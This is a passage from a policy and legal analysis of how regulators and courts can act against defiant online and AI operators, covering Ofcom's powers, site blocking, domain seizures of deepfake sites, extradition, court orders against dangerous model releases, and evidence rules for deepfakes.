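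The provider then closed the gap, but did not pay the fine. On 20 July Ofcom announced that it had run out of legal options. The forum was no longer breaking its duties towards people in the UK, so a court had nothing to act on. Ofcom had considered asking for a conditional order, which would take effect automatically if the forum lifted its block, but the Act does not allow one. Ofcom also could not shut the site down worldwide or prosecute the provider for this kind of breach.

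The threat of an order achieved most of what an order would have, since a block by broadband companies would also have let VPN users through. The main difference is that the provider controls its own block and can remove it in a minute. Ofcom would then have to prepare a new application while people in the UK used the forum. Much of the press treated the outcome as a defeat, and it was one for bereaved families who wanted the forum closed.

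Major search engines also removed their links to the forum after the investigation, though no court had ordered them to. Ofcom wrote to broadband companies to confirm that net neutrality guidance lets them include suicide material in their content filters.

### The changes Ofcom wants

In October 2026 Griffiths sent the Lords committee a list of ways to strengthen the powers:

| Current limit | Suggested change | Who it would affect |
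|---|---|---|
| A court can act only on a continuing breach | Pre-emptive orders against sites that have blocked UK visitors or closed but could easily return | The suicide forum |
| An unpaid fine is not a ground | Orders for non-payment alone | Providers with no UK assets that have since complied |
| An interim order requires a likely breach | Interim orders on suspicion of a breach, if the matter is urgent and serious harm is possible | Sites still under investigation |
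| The Act does not spell out when an order can cover new addresses | Orders that expressly extend to sites with the same content or branding | Operators with mirror sites |

Orders that cover mirror sites are the easiest to defend. English judges already allow something similar in copyright cases, where football leagues can add new streaming servers to a block without returning to court for each one. Nudification operators keep spare domains, so an order limited to one address would achieve little.

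A pre-emptive order would also take nothing more from British visitors while the forum is already blocking them. It would cause a problem only if the operator later wanted to return with a lawful service, and a judge could deal with that by letting the operator apply to lift the order.

Orders for unpaid fines are harder to justify. A pornography site that has introduced proper age checks now complies with the Act, and blocking it over an old debt would also punish adults who use it lawfully. But an operator that can break the rules for a year and then comply without paying the fine has little reason to comply early. A sensible compromise might be to cut off the site's British payments and advertising first, and block access only if that fails.

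A lower threshold for interim orders carries the most risk of error, because Ofcom could then have a site blocked before establishing that it broke any rule. Smith, an internet lawyer and long-standing critic of the Act, argues that the people the Act regulates should be able to predict what it requires of them, and that users also have free expression rights. A week-long block on a site that turns out to be lawful would affect both its operator and its users.

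Griffiths also raised the possibility of letting Ofcom order a provider to take urgent steps without going to court first. This could work well with a large company that intends to obey, but a defiant operator would ignore the order as it ignored everything else.

None of these changes explains why Ofcom hasn't used the power it has. If the figures Tsai quotes from the October hearing are right, three of the sites Ofcom fined were carrying on unchanged. Those sites are presumably still in breach, so Ofcom could apply for an order now. Ofcom may doubt that a judge would find the harm serious enough, especially for a message board that also carries a lot of lawful discussion. Its chair, Ian Cheshire, told the same hearing that the regulator would not take "stupid risk profiles on key legal cases" (Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026)).

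### Blocking one site and blocking many

British courts have ordered blocks on piracy sites since 2011, so there is good evidence on what users do next. *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2020) covers three rounds of blocks. In 2012 the six largest internet providers, with 98% of the market, had to block The Pirate Bay, then the most popular piracy site, followed by 19 more sites in November 2013 and another 53 in November 2014. The providers stopped looking up the sites' domain names, which left all the pirated films online.

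Everyone in the country faced the same blocks, which left no ordinary control group. The researchers instead used tracking data to compare heavy users of the blocked sites with light users. If a block changes behaviour, it should change the heavy users' behaviour most. Visits to the blocked sites fell by 80% to 95%, but the effect on everything else depended on how many sites the courts had blocked:

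| Blocks | Other piracy sites | VPN sites | Paid legal streaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 site, 2012 | More visits | More visits | No lasting change |
| 19 sites, 2013 | Fewer visits to file-hosting sites, no fall for torrent sites | More visits | Up 8% |
| 53 sites, 2014 | Fewer visits | No clear change | Up 7% to 12% |

The percentages apply to people who had used the blocked sites. These people did not use legal services much, so the increase was small in absolute terms. In 2014 it was one extra streaming session per person every four to six months.

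Blocking many sites may have worked better because it frightened people, or because it made piracy more of a nuisance by removing the sites they knew and trusted. Danaher and colleagues favour the second explanation because fear of enforcement should have reduced visits to both file-hosting and torrent sites, but in 2013 only visits to file-hosting sites fell. Many of the blocked sites were directories of links to those hosts, and torrent sites did not depend on the directories.

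The researchers followed users for only three months after each round, and people may have found new piracy sites later. Piracy at unblocked sites was already falling slightly faster among heavy users before the 2014 blocks, so Danaher and colleagues make no claim about how much the blocks changed it. An earlier report on the same blocks, *Website Blocking Revisited*, estimated that total piracy fell by 22% among affected users and suggested that further blocks might achieve less. The film industry helps fund the research centre behind both studies, with gifts that reached $1 million a year according to TorrentFreak's *Pirate Site Blocking Boosts Legal Consumption, Research Finds*. The researchers say the industry has no control over their findings, and it would not have wanted them to find that the 2012 block failed. TorrentFreak's *Pirate Site Blocking Decreases Internet Traffic, Research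 Finds* describes a study of another country, which found that blocking reduced piracy without a significant rise in paid legal viewing.

As with piracy sites, blocking many nudification sites at once would probably work better than blocking one. A British block on Undress.cc alone would send its customers to one of the other 180 or so sites, whereas blocking the 50 largest on the same day would leave many of them searching through unfamiliar ones. But unlike a pirate, who can subscribe to Netflix, somebody who wants a fake nude of a colleague has no lawful substitute and must give up or keep looking. Blocking a chatbot is more like blocking a piracy site, since its users can easily switch to a lawful competitor.

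### When X gave in to Brazil

The operators in the British cases had little to lose in Britain, but X had more than 20 million users in Brazil. In 2024 Alexandre de Moraes, a justice of Brazil's Supreme Court, ordered X to suspend accounts he was investigating for spreading disinformation and attacking democratic institutions. X's owner, Elon Musk, publicly refused, called the orders censorship, and closed the company's Brazilian office in August. Brazilian law requires a foreign company like X to have a legal representative in the country, and X no longer had one.

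On 30 August Moraes ordered internet providers to block X. He had already frozen the Brazilian bank accounts of Starlink, Musk's satellite internet company, to cover X's fines, and in September he had about 18 million reais ($3 million) taken from the two companies. When a technical change made X briefly reachable again, he added a fine of 5 million reais a day. X then suspended the user accounts at issue, appointed a representative and paid the remaining fines, bringing the total to roughly $5 million. Moraes lifted the block on 8 October, after 39 days.

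In the deterrence condition, a nationwide block adds the whole value of that country's market to L. For X, that loss evidently outweighed the value of defiance, though the freeze on Starlink's money must have helped. A British court could not easily take one company's money to pay another's fine. Rumble, a much smaller video site, faced the same demand from Moraes in February 2025. It sued him in Florida instead of complying, and he blocked it. A block therefore works best on a defiant operator with a big local business. X has such a business in Britain, but 4chan probably does not.

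The Brazilian block also took X away from more than 20 million people, most of whom used it lawfully. Moraes threatened to fine anyone who reached X through a VPN 50,000 reais (about $9,000) a day. Many of his orders against accounts were secret, so the public could not judge whether they were justified. The United States imposed sanctions on him in July 2025 and lifted them that December. A British court that blocked X over Grok would have to expect a similar reaction.

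### Seizing a domain

A domain seizure can work everywhere, unlike a block, which works in one country. American authorities are well placed to seize .com addresses because the company that runs the .com registry is in Virginia. With a warrant, investigators can have an address redirected to a police notice even if the site's owner and servers are abroad.

In June 2026, the US Justice Department seized the domains CFake.com and SOCFake.com, which published fake nude images of famous women. TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026) reports that prosecutors called it the first domain seizure under the Take It Down Act. The Act lets the government take property used in the offence, in this case the domains. For images of adults, the offence applies only if the image is not a matter of public concern and the publisher intends or causes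 harm. One of the women had told investigators that the images caused her psychological harm, which was useful evidence that the harm condition was met.

The site had operated openly. In its terms, the operators invited any celebrity who objected to contact them, then asked why she felt disadvantaged when nearly every other famous woman was on the site too. Italian police had alerted the Americans and shared evidence with France, where police arrested a 47-year-old man in Nice on 10 June and accused him of being an administrator. French investigators counted about 300,000 images and 7,000 videos of 14,000 people.

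Manhattan's district attorney, Alvin Bragg, announced a second seizure on 14 September. His office took 12 websites with AI-generated sexual images of about 1,200 people, most of them public figures. The office believes this was the largest seizure of its kind (Cole, 2026, *New York Seizes 12 Celebrity Deepfake Websites*). It may have been the largest by number of sites, but CFake depicted more than ten times as many people. Bragg relied on a 2023 New York law that makes sexual deepfakes a crime, and said his office could act "as long as that website is accessible from Manhattan".

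Bragg's claim closely resembles the one Americans object to when Ofcom makes it. It arguably goes further, because Ofcom could also point to 4chan's sales pitch about its British audience. Unlike Ofcom, Bragg could probably use American companies to take the sites away, and did not need a foreign court to collect anything.

Neither office seems to have published anything on whether copies have appeared or where CFake's 200,000 account holders went. Earlier seizures give some reason for pessimism. In November 2022 American authorities seized more than 200 domains belonging to Z-Library, a huge collection of pirated books. The library stayed available on the dark web and returned to the ordinary web by February 2023, giving each user a personal address, which made further seizures harder.

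Seizing a domain, like a blocking order, leaves the files on the operator's server. Seizing the servers is more effective. Danaher and colleagues contrast the British blocks with the closure of Megaupload, a file-hosting service whose servers American authorities took offline in 2012. The closure removed an enormous amount of pirated material, and two studies found that it increased sales of blockbuster films. The arrest in Nice could likewise matter more than the domain seizure if French police also obtained the administrator's files and passwords. A nudification service relies on an image model, which the operator can download again, so a server seizure would set it back less than it would set back a gallery.

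Seizures can also take down lawful sites, because investigators usually get the warrant before the owner can reply. In February 2011 the US Department of Homeland Security seized mooo.com while pursuing child abuse images, without realising that about 84,000 unrelated sites shared the domain. For a few days, visitors to those sites saw a notice about child pornography. The previous November, US authorities had seized the domain of Dajaz1, a hip-hop blog, over alleged copyright infringement. They returned it more than a year later without bringing any charge. A gallery of 300,000 AI-generated fake nudes is a much clearer case for seizure, but the same procedure would apply to a political satire site that a prosecutor had misjudged.

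### What prison prevents

Criminologists use the word incapacitation for crimes that imprisonment prevents simply because the offender is locked up. It works on people whom threats do not impress, which makes it attractive against defiant operators. A rough formula for it is:

offences prevented = n × y × (1 − s)

Here n is the number of offences the person would have committed or enabled each year, y is the number of years in prison, and s is the share of those offences that would happen anyway because other people take over.

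Suppose a man makes 200 fake nudes a year of women he knows, and spends five years in prison. Nobody else is likely to take his place, so the sentence prevents about 1,000 images. Suppose instead that he runs a service that makes 200,000 images a year, and that 95% of its customers would move to a rival if it closed. Imprisoning him for five years still prevents 50,000 images, if he would otherwise have stayed in business that long. Because of displacement, prison prevents a much smaller share of an operator's images, but it can still prevent more images in total.

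James Strahler of Ohio, the first person sentenced under the Take It Down Act, was more like the man in the first example. A federal court sentenced him to 15 years in September 2026. According to Cole, his devices held over 3,000 abuse images, some real and some made with AI. He had also threatened many victims with violence, and his guilty plea covered cyberstalking and obscene images of child sexual abuse as well as deepfakes of adults.

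Most of Strahler's 15-year sentence probably came from the older offences, though headlines tended to credit the new Act with all of it. The Act's maximum is two years for publishing a deepfake of an adult and three for one of a child. A man who had only published fake nudes of one adult could expect a much shorter sentence. Strahler also lived where the police could easily arrest him and used AI tools that other people had made, so his case is not evidence about operators.

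Britain's Crime and Policing Act 2026 makes it a crime to make, adapt, possess or supply an image generator made or adapted to produce child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. The police do not have to show that anyone used the generator. This is one of the few rules that could reach someone running an open-weight model alone at home, because it does not depend on a supplier, a customer or a victim who complains. It covers a small add-on trained to produce such images, but not an ordinary image model that could be misused.

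Police still have to find the person, and they have little reason to search a private computer. They will probably find most of these tools while searching devices for something else. The offence then lets prosecutors charge someone who has deleted the images but kept the generator.

### Arrest and extradition

An operator who stays in a friendly country can ignore a foreign arrest warrant for years, but risks arrest when travelling. In 2022 Argentine police arrested two Russians accused of running Z-Library, at the request of the United States. In August 2024 French police arrested Pavel Durov, the founder of the messaging service Telegram, when he landed near Paris. Prosecutors accused him of complicity in crimes on Telegram and of refusing to give investigators information. A month later Telegram announced that it would hand over suspects' phone numbers and internet addresses in response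 to valid legal requests, which it had previously done only in terrorism cases. Durov denied wrongdoing and said that much of this was not new, but the timing suggests that the arrest had some effect.

If the suspect is in another country, prosecutors usually need extradition. Most treaties require dual criminality, which means that the conduct must be a crime in both countries, and they typically set a minimum possible sentence of about a year. These conditions would have quite different results for different AI operators:

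- Britain could not extradite Gab's chief executive from the United States over lawful political opinions, because they are not a crime there.
- A person who sells child abuse images has few places to hide in law, since most countries treat that as a serious crime.
- The EU's ban on nudification systems carries fines rather than prison, so breaking it would not by itself support an extradition request.
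- New York's deepfake offence is a misdemeanour with a maximum of 364 days in jail, just under the minimum in many treaties. Bragg would need a more serious charge to bring an operator from abroad.

Publishing sexual deepfakes without consent is a crime in both France and the United States, so the man arrested in Nice might meet the test. But France does not extradite its own citizens to the United States, so if he is French, a French court would have to try him. That may be just as good for the women depicted on CFake, if French prosecutors pursue the case.

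Extradition can also take so long that the original threat has disappeared. New Zealand police arrested Megaupload's founder, Kim Dotcom, in January 2012. His lawyers argued for years about whether the American copyright charges matched crimes in New Zealand, and the justice minister did not sign the extradition order until August 2024. Z-Library's alleged operators escaped from house arrest in Argentina the same year. Still, Megaupload never reopened, and Dotcom would have been a more dangerous competitor to the film studios if he had not spent those years fighting the case.

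### Stopping a model before its release

All of these powers come too late for an open-weight model that could help someone build a biological weapon. A court can punish the developer for publishing the files, but it cannot recover the copies people have already downloaded.

The AI developer Anthropic has proposed that courts be able to intervene earlier. In a letter of 15 October 2026 to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, it suggested that independent evaluators tell California's attorney general about dangerous models. Where a model seemed to pose a risk of catastrophe in the near future, the attorney general could ask a court to stop its release, its use inside the company, or further work on it. *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Newsom had set up a working group in September to strengthen the state's AI safety laws.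 OpenAI's letter supported shutdown controls and auditors inside AI companies, but not court orders.

Anthropic would be subject to such orders itself, which makes the proposal more credible, though rules of this kind can also burden smaller competitors more. An obvious doubt is whether an order would stop a developer who intended to publish anyway. It would add several things that a statute alone does not:

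- The developer would be in contempt of court if it published, and a judge can fine or jail people for contempt much faster than prosecutors can try them for a crime.
- An injunction generally also binds employees and others who knowingly help to break it. An engineer asked to upload the files, or a repository asked to host them, would have a personal reason to refuse.
- The attorney general could act before anyone had suffered harm.

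Hundreds of people at a large company could refuse to help release a model, report the plan or resign, whereas a founder with the only copy of a small model could release it alone. Uploading a model of 1,000 gigabytes takes a little over two hours on a one-gigabit connection, so a court would have to act before the upload began to stop it.

Defense Distributed, a Texas company whose founder, Cody Wilson, openly opposed gun control, put designs for 3D-printed guns online on 27 July 2018. A federal judge in Seattle ordered a halt four days later, but this was too late to keep the designs from spreading, because people had already downloaded them thousands of times and other sites had copies. The judge extended the order in August, and Wilson responded by taking the files off the open web and selling them directly to American customers, which he argued the order did not forbid.

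A developer would also argue that an order against publication is a prior restraint, the form of censorship that American courts distrust most. Courts have not settled whether model weights count as speech. In 1979 the government persuaded a federal judge to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper in Wisconsin published much of the same information. A case over an AI model could end the same way if a developer in another country released a model with similar abilities during the hearing.

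California might also be a less favourable place for these orders than Washington. In *Walker v. City of Birmingham* (1967), the US Supreme Court upheld contempt convictions for civil rights marchers who had disobeyed an injunction. It refused to consider whether the injunction was constitutional because the marchers had not challenged it in court first. California's state courts have allowed that defence since *In re Berry* (1968), so people there can disobey an injunction and argue in the contempt case that it was unconstitutional. A defiant developer could therefore publish a model despite an injunction and take the chance that a judge would later find the injunction unconstitutional.

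The attorney general would also have to know about the model in time. Anthropic's plan depends on evaluators who can examine the model and on outside auditors who work inside leading AI companies. A small developer that secretly trains a published model further would have neither. Legislators could allow orders against developers who refuse an evaluation, but someone would still have to discover the model first.

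## Evidence that rules create

A court can only act on what someone can prove, and an operator who hides or refuses to talk leaves claimants with little evidence. Lawmakers can respond by changing what a claimant has to prove. Someone who sues a website under general legal principles usually has to prove that the owner owed her a duty, broke it, knew or should have known what was happening, and caused her harm.

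Suppose she has an 80% chance of proving each of these, independently of the others. Her chance of proving all four is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. If a statute means she doesn't have to prove knowledge or harm, her chance rises to 64%. A regulator that only has to show an operator ignored a letter might have a 95% chance. In reality, a document that proves the breach often helps to prove knowledge too, so the gain is usually smaller.

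In the deterrence condition for fines, easier proof raises p, the chance of enforcement. It does nothing for A, the assets within reach.

### How much proof each power needs

Courts demand more certainty for more drastic measures:

| Standard | What it means | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| No suspicion needed | The regulator needs the information for its work | An Ofcom information notice |
| Reasonable grounds for believing | Facts that would lead a sensible person to believe it | A provisional notice from Ofcom |
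| Probable cause | A fair probability, based on specific facts | An arrest, a search warrant or a domain seizure in the United States |
| Balance of probabilities (Americans say "preponderance of the evidence") | More likely than not | Damages, civil penalties, most injunctions and Ofcom's fines |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | No sensible doubt remains | A criminal conviction, and so prison |

Only the balance of probabilities corresponds to an obvious number, more than 50%. When the legal scholar C.M.A. McCauliff surveyed American federal judges for a 1982 article, their average answers were roughly 45% for probable cause and 90% for proof beyond reasonable doubt. California also has an intermediate standard, "clear and convincing" evidence, which it generally requires for punitive damages.

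American investigators can therefore seize a site's domain on evidence far too weak to imprison its owner. To keep the domain permanently, they normally have to prove their case on the balance of probabilities.

### The missing consent form

California's AB 621, which also makes suppliers liable after a notice, changes what a victim has to prove against the owner of a nudification service. The law treats anyone who owns, operates or controls such a service as having created and intentionally disclosed the images. It also presumes that the owner knew the victim had not consented, unless the owner produces evidence of the victim's express written consent.

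Without the provision on disclosure, the owner of a nudification service could argue that he had disclosed nothing. The statute defines disclosure as making material available to the public, and these services normally send the picture only to the customer who ordered it.

A typical owner will find it almost impossible to rebut the presumption about consent, because a box that the customer ticks to say "I have permission" is far from enough. Consent requires a plain-language agreement that the depicted person signed knowingly and voluntarily, and that gives a general description of the sexual material and the work it will appear in. She can withdraw within three business days, unless she had at least 72 hours to review the agreement or her lawyer, agent or manager approved it in writing.

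AB 621 also stops the owner from using two disclaimers as defences: a label on the image stating that the woman took no part in it, and a term on the website forbidding users to undress people without consent. Ruling out the second matters because, according to the City Attorney's complaint in San Francisco's 2024 lawsuit, several sites told users to obtain consent but accepted any photograph without checking.

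The lawsuit predates AB 621, so David Chiu's office had to argue from the sites' own advertising that the owners knew what they were doing. One site invited visitors to "See Anybody Nude for FREE". Another suggested that customers use it instead of "wasting time taking her out on dates". This is strong evidence, but an owner who advertised more carefully would have left much less of it, and under AB 621 a prosecutor can win against that owner too.

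Without a presumption of guilty knowledge, the woman would have to prove a negative, whereas an owner who had her consent could settle the matter with one document. American pornography producers already have to keep records proving that their performers are adults, so keeping signed agreements would be a modest burden for a lawful business. An owner could forge a signature, but the woman could testify that she never signed, and he would also have committed fraud.

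The presumption helps less against an owner who ignores the case entirely, because a court entering a default judgment would generally accept that he knew even without it. It makes the most difference when the owner sends a lawyer to argue that he trusted his customers.

Prosecutors also can't use the same device to convict anyone. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), the US Supreme Court held that a judge may not tell a jury to presume the intent that a crime requires, because the state has to prove every element of the crime beyond a reasonable doubt. A prosecutor using the Take It Down Act therefore has to prove what the defendant knew.

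### The unanswered letter

When the law requires companies to keep records and answer questions, a regulator can build a complete case from a company's failure to respond. To impose its first fine on 4chan, Ofcom had to show that the Online Safety Act covered the site, that it had properly sent two information notices, and that 4chan had not supplied the information.

According to *Lessons Learnt from Ofcom's First Enforcement of the Online Safety Act*, an analysis by the law firm Katten, Ofcom set out in detail how it had served the notices and why the Act applied. A service can fall under the Act if it has a significant number of UK users, and Ofcom relied on 4chan's own figure of 7%. Ofcom also recorded that it had offered 4chan an introductory meeting on 27 March and again on 8 April 2025, before it sent any formal notice. 4chan did not respond, and Ofcom treated the lack of cooperation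 as an aggravating factor when it set the £20,000 penalty.

A failure to answer a regulator is also quicker to prove than other violations. Ofcom fined 4chan over the unanswered requests four months after opening its investigation, but took nine months to reach a decision on age checks, risk assessment and terms of service.

Ofcom wanted 4chan's worldwide revenue because it uses that figure to judge how large a fine should be. An operator gains little by hiding a small revenue, because the maximum fine is £18 million for any company that earns less than £180 million a year. A larger company could gain more by hiding its revenue, but large companies tend to publish accounts.

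Ofcom can demand information from a service's operator, its suppliers, and anyone else who appears to have what Ofcom needs. If the operator does not respond, a payment company with a London office can be a better source on the operator's income.

Most of this should also apply to chatbots and image generators that fall under the Act. The developer of an open-weight model could tell Ofcom how it trained and tested the model, but usually not what other people do with their copies.

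### How far Ofcom's questions can go

Meta, TikTok and X, which do have British offices and assets, tested the limits of this power in 2026. In February Ofcom sent them notices asking for six kinds of information, including user numbers, moderation figures, how many UK users had appealed against moderation decisions and how many people had seen harmful content. X called this "the most burdensome information request X has received from any regulator" and put the cost in the millions of pounds, according to The Straits Times' *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against British watchdog* (2026).

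The High Court rejected the challenge on 30 October. Hudson (2026), in *Social media giants must provide ‘vast’ amounts of data to Ofcom*, calls it the first legal test of the power. The companies had five grounds, of which three are the most useful for understanding where the limits lie:

- **A more specific power.** The Act has a separate system for making companies publish transparency reports, which covers less information and could not have started until June 2026. The companies said Ofcom was using its general power to get around those limits. The court agreed that a regulator may not do that, but found that the two powers have different purposes. Transparency reports inform the public, whereas Ofcom wanted this data for its own use and might not even be allowed to publish it.
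- **A closed mind.** TikTok argued that Ofcom had wanted an in-house database since at least late 2024 and had looked for a justification afterwards. A decision is unlawful if a fair-minded observer would see a real possibility that the regulator had made up its mind in advance. The court accepted that Ofcom may have been inclined to collect the data, but it had consulted the companies first and remained open to persuasion.
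- **The burden.** The court did not accept that the requests were disproportionate.

*Information notices under the Online Safety Act* (Administrative Court Blog, 2026) covers the first two of these arguments and reports that the court considered the one about transparency reports too weak to go to a full hearing. Ofcom's power is therefore broad, but Ofcom must still need the information for its online safety work, and a request out of proportion to that need would be unlawful.

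The ruling provides little direct evidence about defiant operators, because Meta, TikTok and X challenged the notices in an English court and had large fines to fear if they ignored the result. 4chan has never brought such a challenge in England. If it did, it would now find it harder to win by arguing that Ofcom has no right to ask these questions at all, but the ruling does not help Ofcom collect money from 4chan.

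### Penalties without a named victim

AB 621 lets a public prosecutor win without proving that any depicted person suffered actual harm. This is useful because many victims never learn that a fake exists, and a teenager who does know may not want to describe it in court. A victim who sues must still have suffered harm, but she can ask for statutory damages instead of proving the harm's dollar value.

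The prosecutors who seized CFake under the Take It Down Act would have needed other evidence of harm or intent if no victim had come forward.

AB 621 changes less for Chiu than it appears to, because California's Unfair Competition Law, which he used in 2024, already let public prosecutors seek penalties without an injured victim. But that law required him to show that the sites were breaking some other law, so his complaint combined several state and federal statutes that legislators had mostly written with individual offenders in mind. AB 621 gives him one law that specifically covers this kind of business.

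The prosecutor still has to prove a violation involving a real person rather than an AI-generated face. Someone also has to find the images and count them. AB 621 makes it easier to hand them over by protecting anyone who discloses an image while reporting unlawful activity or taking part in legal proceedings.

When prosecutors don't have to prove harm, people can face large penalties for pictures that hurt nobody, such as a fake that its maker deleted after a minute. This drawback seems minor for a service built to undress strangers in photos, since the owner cannot know which customers will delete the picture and which will send it to a classroom. The case for dropping proof of harm would be much weaker if a law covered chatbot answers in general, most of which harm nobody even when they are wrong.

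### What a declaration of defiance proves

Many laws impose heavier penalties on people who break them knowingly or wilfully. Prosecutors usually have to infer that state of mind from circumstances, but an operator who openly defies the rules may state it in public posts on X.

A public refusal shows that the operator has heard of the rule, so he can't later plead ignorance. If he quotes the regulator's letter, it also shows that he received it, although he can still dispute whether it was validly served, as 4chan did. A refusal can also show that a product works as intended. If Arya's antisemitic answers broke some law, Andrew Torba's remark that Grok's "temporary bug" was a "foundational feature" of Arya would be excellent evidence that they were no accident.

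Under AB 621, the relevant state of mind is malice. It means either an intent to harm the depicted person or "despicable conduct" with a willful and knowing disregard of her rights. The second version requires that the owner was aware of the probable harm and deliberately failed to avoid it. A finding of malice changes the sums considerably:

| Who sues | Without malice | With malice |
|---|---|---|
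| Public prosecutor | $25,000 per violation | $50,000 per violation |
| Victim, statutory damages for each work | $1,500 to $50,000 | Up to $250,000 |

The penalties a prosecutor can seek are fixed, so malice doubles them automatically. For a victim, malice only raises the maximum award, and a judge could still give her far less.

Malice under AB 621 concerns the woman in the picture, and an owner can despise California's legislature without wishing her any harm. A manifesto against government regulation is therefore weaker evidence of malice than the advertisement about not taking a woman out on dates, which shows what the owner thought about the women. A mocking reply to a victim's email asking the owner to stop would be stronger evidence still.

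One possible answer from operators is that announcing an intention to disobey is usually protected speech in the United States. That protection prevents a government from punishing the announcement itself. But in *Wisconsin v. Mitchell* (1993), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment does not stop prosecutors from using a person's words as evidence of motive or intent. The words must be relevant to the case, which matters for ideological operators. In *Dawson v. Delaware* (1992), the court overturned a death sentence because jurors had heard that the defendant belonged to a white racist gang, which had nothing to do with his crime. A prosecutor could therefore quote a neo-Nazi operator's plans for his image generator, but could not quote his views on race merely to make the jury dislike him.

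An operator may also answer that it sincerely believed the law was void. The leading case is *Cheek v. United States* (1991), about an airline pilot who stopped paying income tax. The Supreme Court said that someone who honestly misunderstands what tax law requires does not break it "willfully", even if the misunderstanding is unreasonable. But it refused to extend this to a belief that the tax laws are unconstitutional, because such a belief shows that the person has studied the law and knows what it requires. An operator who argues at length that a statute violates the First Amendment is in a similar position.

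Cheek's case concerned tax crimes, and other laws define wilfulness differently. In some civil cases, a company that followed a reasonable reading of an unclear statute has not acted wilfully, even if that reading was wrong. A company that asks a court to rule before it acts, as xAI did in Minnesota, gives a judge much better evidence of good faith than one that posts a joke.

The hardest problem for the prosecutor is again collection. Suppose Chiu proves 20 violations. Without malice the penalty is $500,000, and with malice it is $1 million. What the finding adds depends on the assets he can reach:

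| Assets within reach | Collected without malice | Collected with malice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| $300,000 | $300,000 | $300,000 | $0 |
| $800,000 | $500,000 | $800,000 | $300,000 |
| $5 million | $500,000 | $1 million | $500,000 |

Proof of malice doesn't help against a defendant who couldn't pay the ordinary penalty. It can also leave the victim worse off, because California law bars insurers from paying for wilful acts by the people they insure. If the defendant's only asset is an insurance policy, the victim's lawyer may prefer to argue that the harm was caused by carelessness rather than malice.

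Proving the owner's malice could help her later if he goes bankrupt. In the United States, bankruptcy usually frees an individual from a civil judgment, but not from a debt for a "willful and malicious injury". The Supreme Court reads this narrowly, as requiring an intent to injure, so proving that he disregarded her rights might not be enough. If she does prove intent, he will still owe her the money when he next has some.

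### From a picture to a person

All these devices assume that the claimant knows whom to accuse. A victim often has only a picture, and getting from there to a defendant takes several steps:

1. She works out which service made the picture.
2. She finds out which company or person runs the service.
3. If she also wants to sue the customer, she links the picture to an account and the account to someone she can name.

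The picture alone seldom shows which service made it. According to Chiu's complaint, nudification sites adapt open-source image models, and older versions keep circulating after the developers add safeguards to new ones. Dozens of sites may run close variants of the same model, and someone who downloads it can produce a very similar image at home.

Suppliers' records are usually more helpful. The complaint describes one site where users could sign in through Google, Discord or X and, the city believed, pay through Apple Pay, PayPal, Venmo, Cash App or cryptocurrency. All of these services except the cryptocurrency networks have customer records that might identify a user. The sign-in record ties a person to the site, the payment record shows when he bought credits, and the operator's server may hold the photograph he uploaded.

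American police can obtain the basic account details in these records with a subpoena, which does not require probable cause, but they generally need a warrant, which does, to read stored messages and files. Victims can also ask a court for a subpoena, but federal law generally prevents providers from giving private litigants the contents of customers' communications.

The United States has no general law requiring online companies to keep their logs, and many delete them after weeks or months. Police can tell a provider to preserve what it has for 90 days, and renew the request once, while they apply for a warrant. AB 621 gives a victim three years to sue from the day she discovered the image or should have discovered it, but the logs that identify the maker may be deleted long before that period ends.

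Even complete records may identify only an account, not the person who used it. A teenager can use his brother's login, and an operator can register a company under a false name. In a civil claim, an account in someone's name and a motive may be enough to show that the person was more likely than not responsible. A criminal court would probably require more evidence, such as the picture at issue on the suspect's phone.

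### Is the evidence itself real?

AI also makes it easier to fake evidence. Under U.S. Federal Rule of Evidence 901, someone who offers a recording or a screenshot needs only enough support for a jury to find it genuine. Testimony from a witness who says "that is what I saw" is normally enough.

The federal advisory committee on evidence rules has drafted an addition, Rule 901(c), for suspected deepfakes. Under the draft, described in Furman (2026), *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, a party who says an item is an AI fabrication would first have to offer evidence that could lead a reasonable person to agree. The other side would then have to persuade the judge that the item is more likely than not authentic, and a witness's word would not ordinarily be enough.

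This is not an obstacle in most suits over fake nudes, since everyone agrees that the picture is fake. According to *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026), the September draft exempts items that a party presents as fakes.

Chatbot cases are harder. Suppose a mother sues a company because its chatbot encouraged her son to harm himself, and her evidence is a set of screenshots. The company can say that anyone could have faked them. If it keeps logs, they will usually settle the question. If it doesn't, Rule 901(c) would help the mother, because she would not have to prove anything more in response to a bare accusation of fakery. A company that refuses to keep records would also have little evidence to support that accusation.

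Detection software is unlikely to resolve such disputes. Brinsa reports that on 15 October 2026 the committee heard from Shira Anderson, a policy lawyer at OpenAI, who did not expect a scientific method for detecting AI images to exist in the future. Devin Norder of Meta said people can't tell the output of recent models from authentic material. Courts may therefore have to rely more on a file's history, such as its metadata, the original copy and a record of who has handled it. Much of this information also belongs to suppliers.

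Deepfake challenges have so far been rare in federal court. In a survey with 931 replies from federal judges, 15, or under 2%, said that a party had challenged a photograph, video or recording as a deepfake. The figure excludes fakes that nobody questioned. False evidence can lead to an indictment. Brinsa describes a Texas case in which a grand jury indicted someone based on fabricated audiovisual material that an informant had given the government. The government later dropped the case, and nobody has established that the informant used AI.

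### Where Rule 707 stands

A related proposal, Federal Rule of Evidence 707, concerns evidence that openly comes from AI. An expert who relies on an AI tool already has to show that the tool is reliable, but a police officer with no technical training might just report the tool's output. Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, gives the example of an officer who testifies that ChatGPT concluded that the defendant was the perpetrator. He argues that no current rule squarely prevents this (Legal Theory Blog, *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, 2026).

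Rule 707 would apply the experts' reliability test to the machine's output. It is not in force, and it is not close:

- In August 2025 the committee released it for public comment. More than 70 written comments followed, according to the law firm Baker Botts.
- On 7 May 2026 the committee declined to move it forward. It had redrafted the rule to cover "artificial intelligence" instead of anything "machine-generated", to require notice to the other side, and to demand an expert in all but exceptional cases. The new version would need another round of public comment.
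- A week later, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect.
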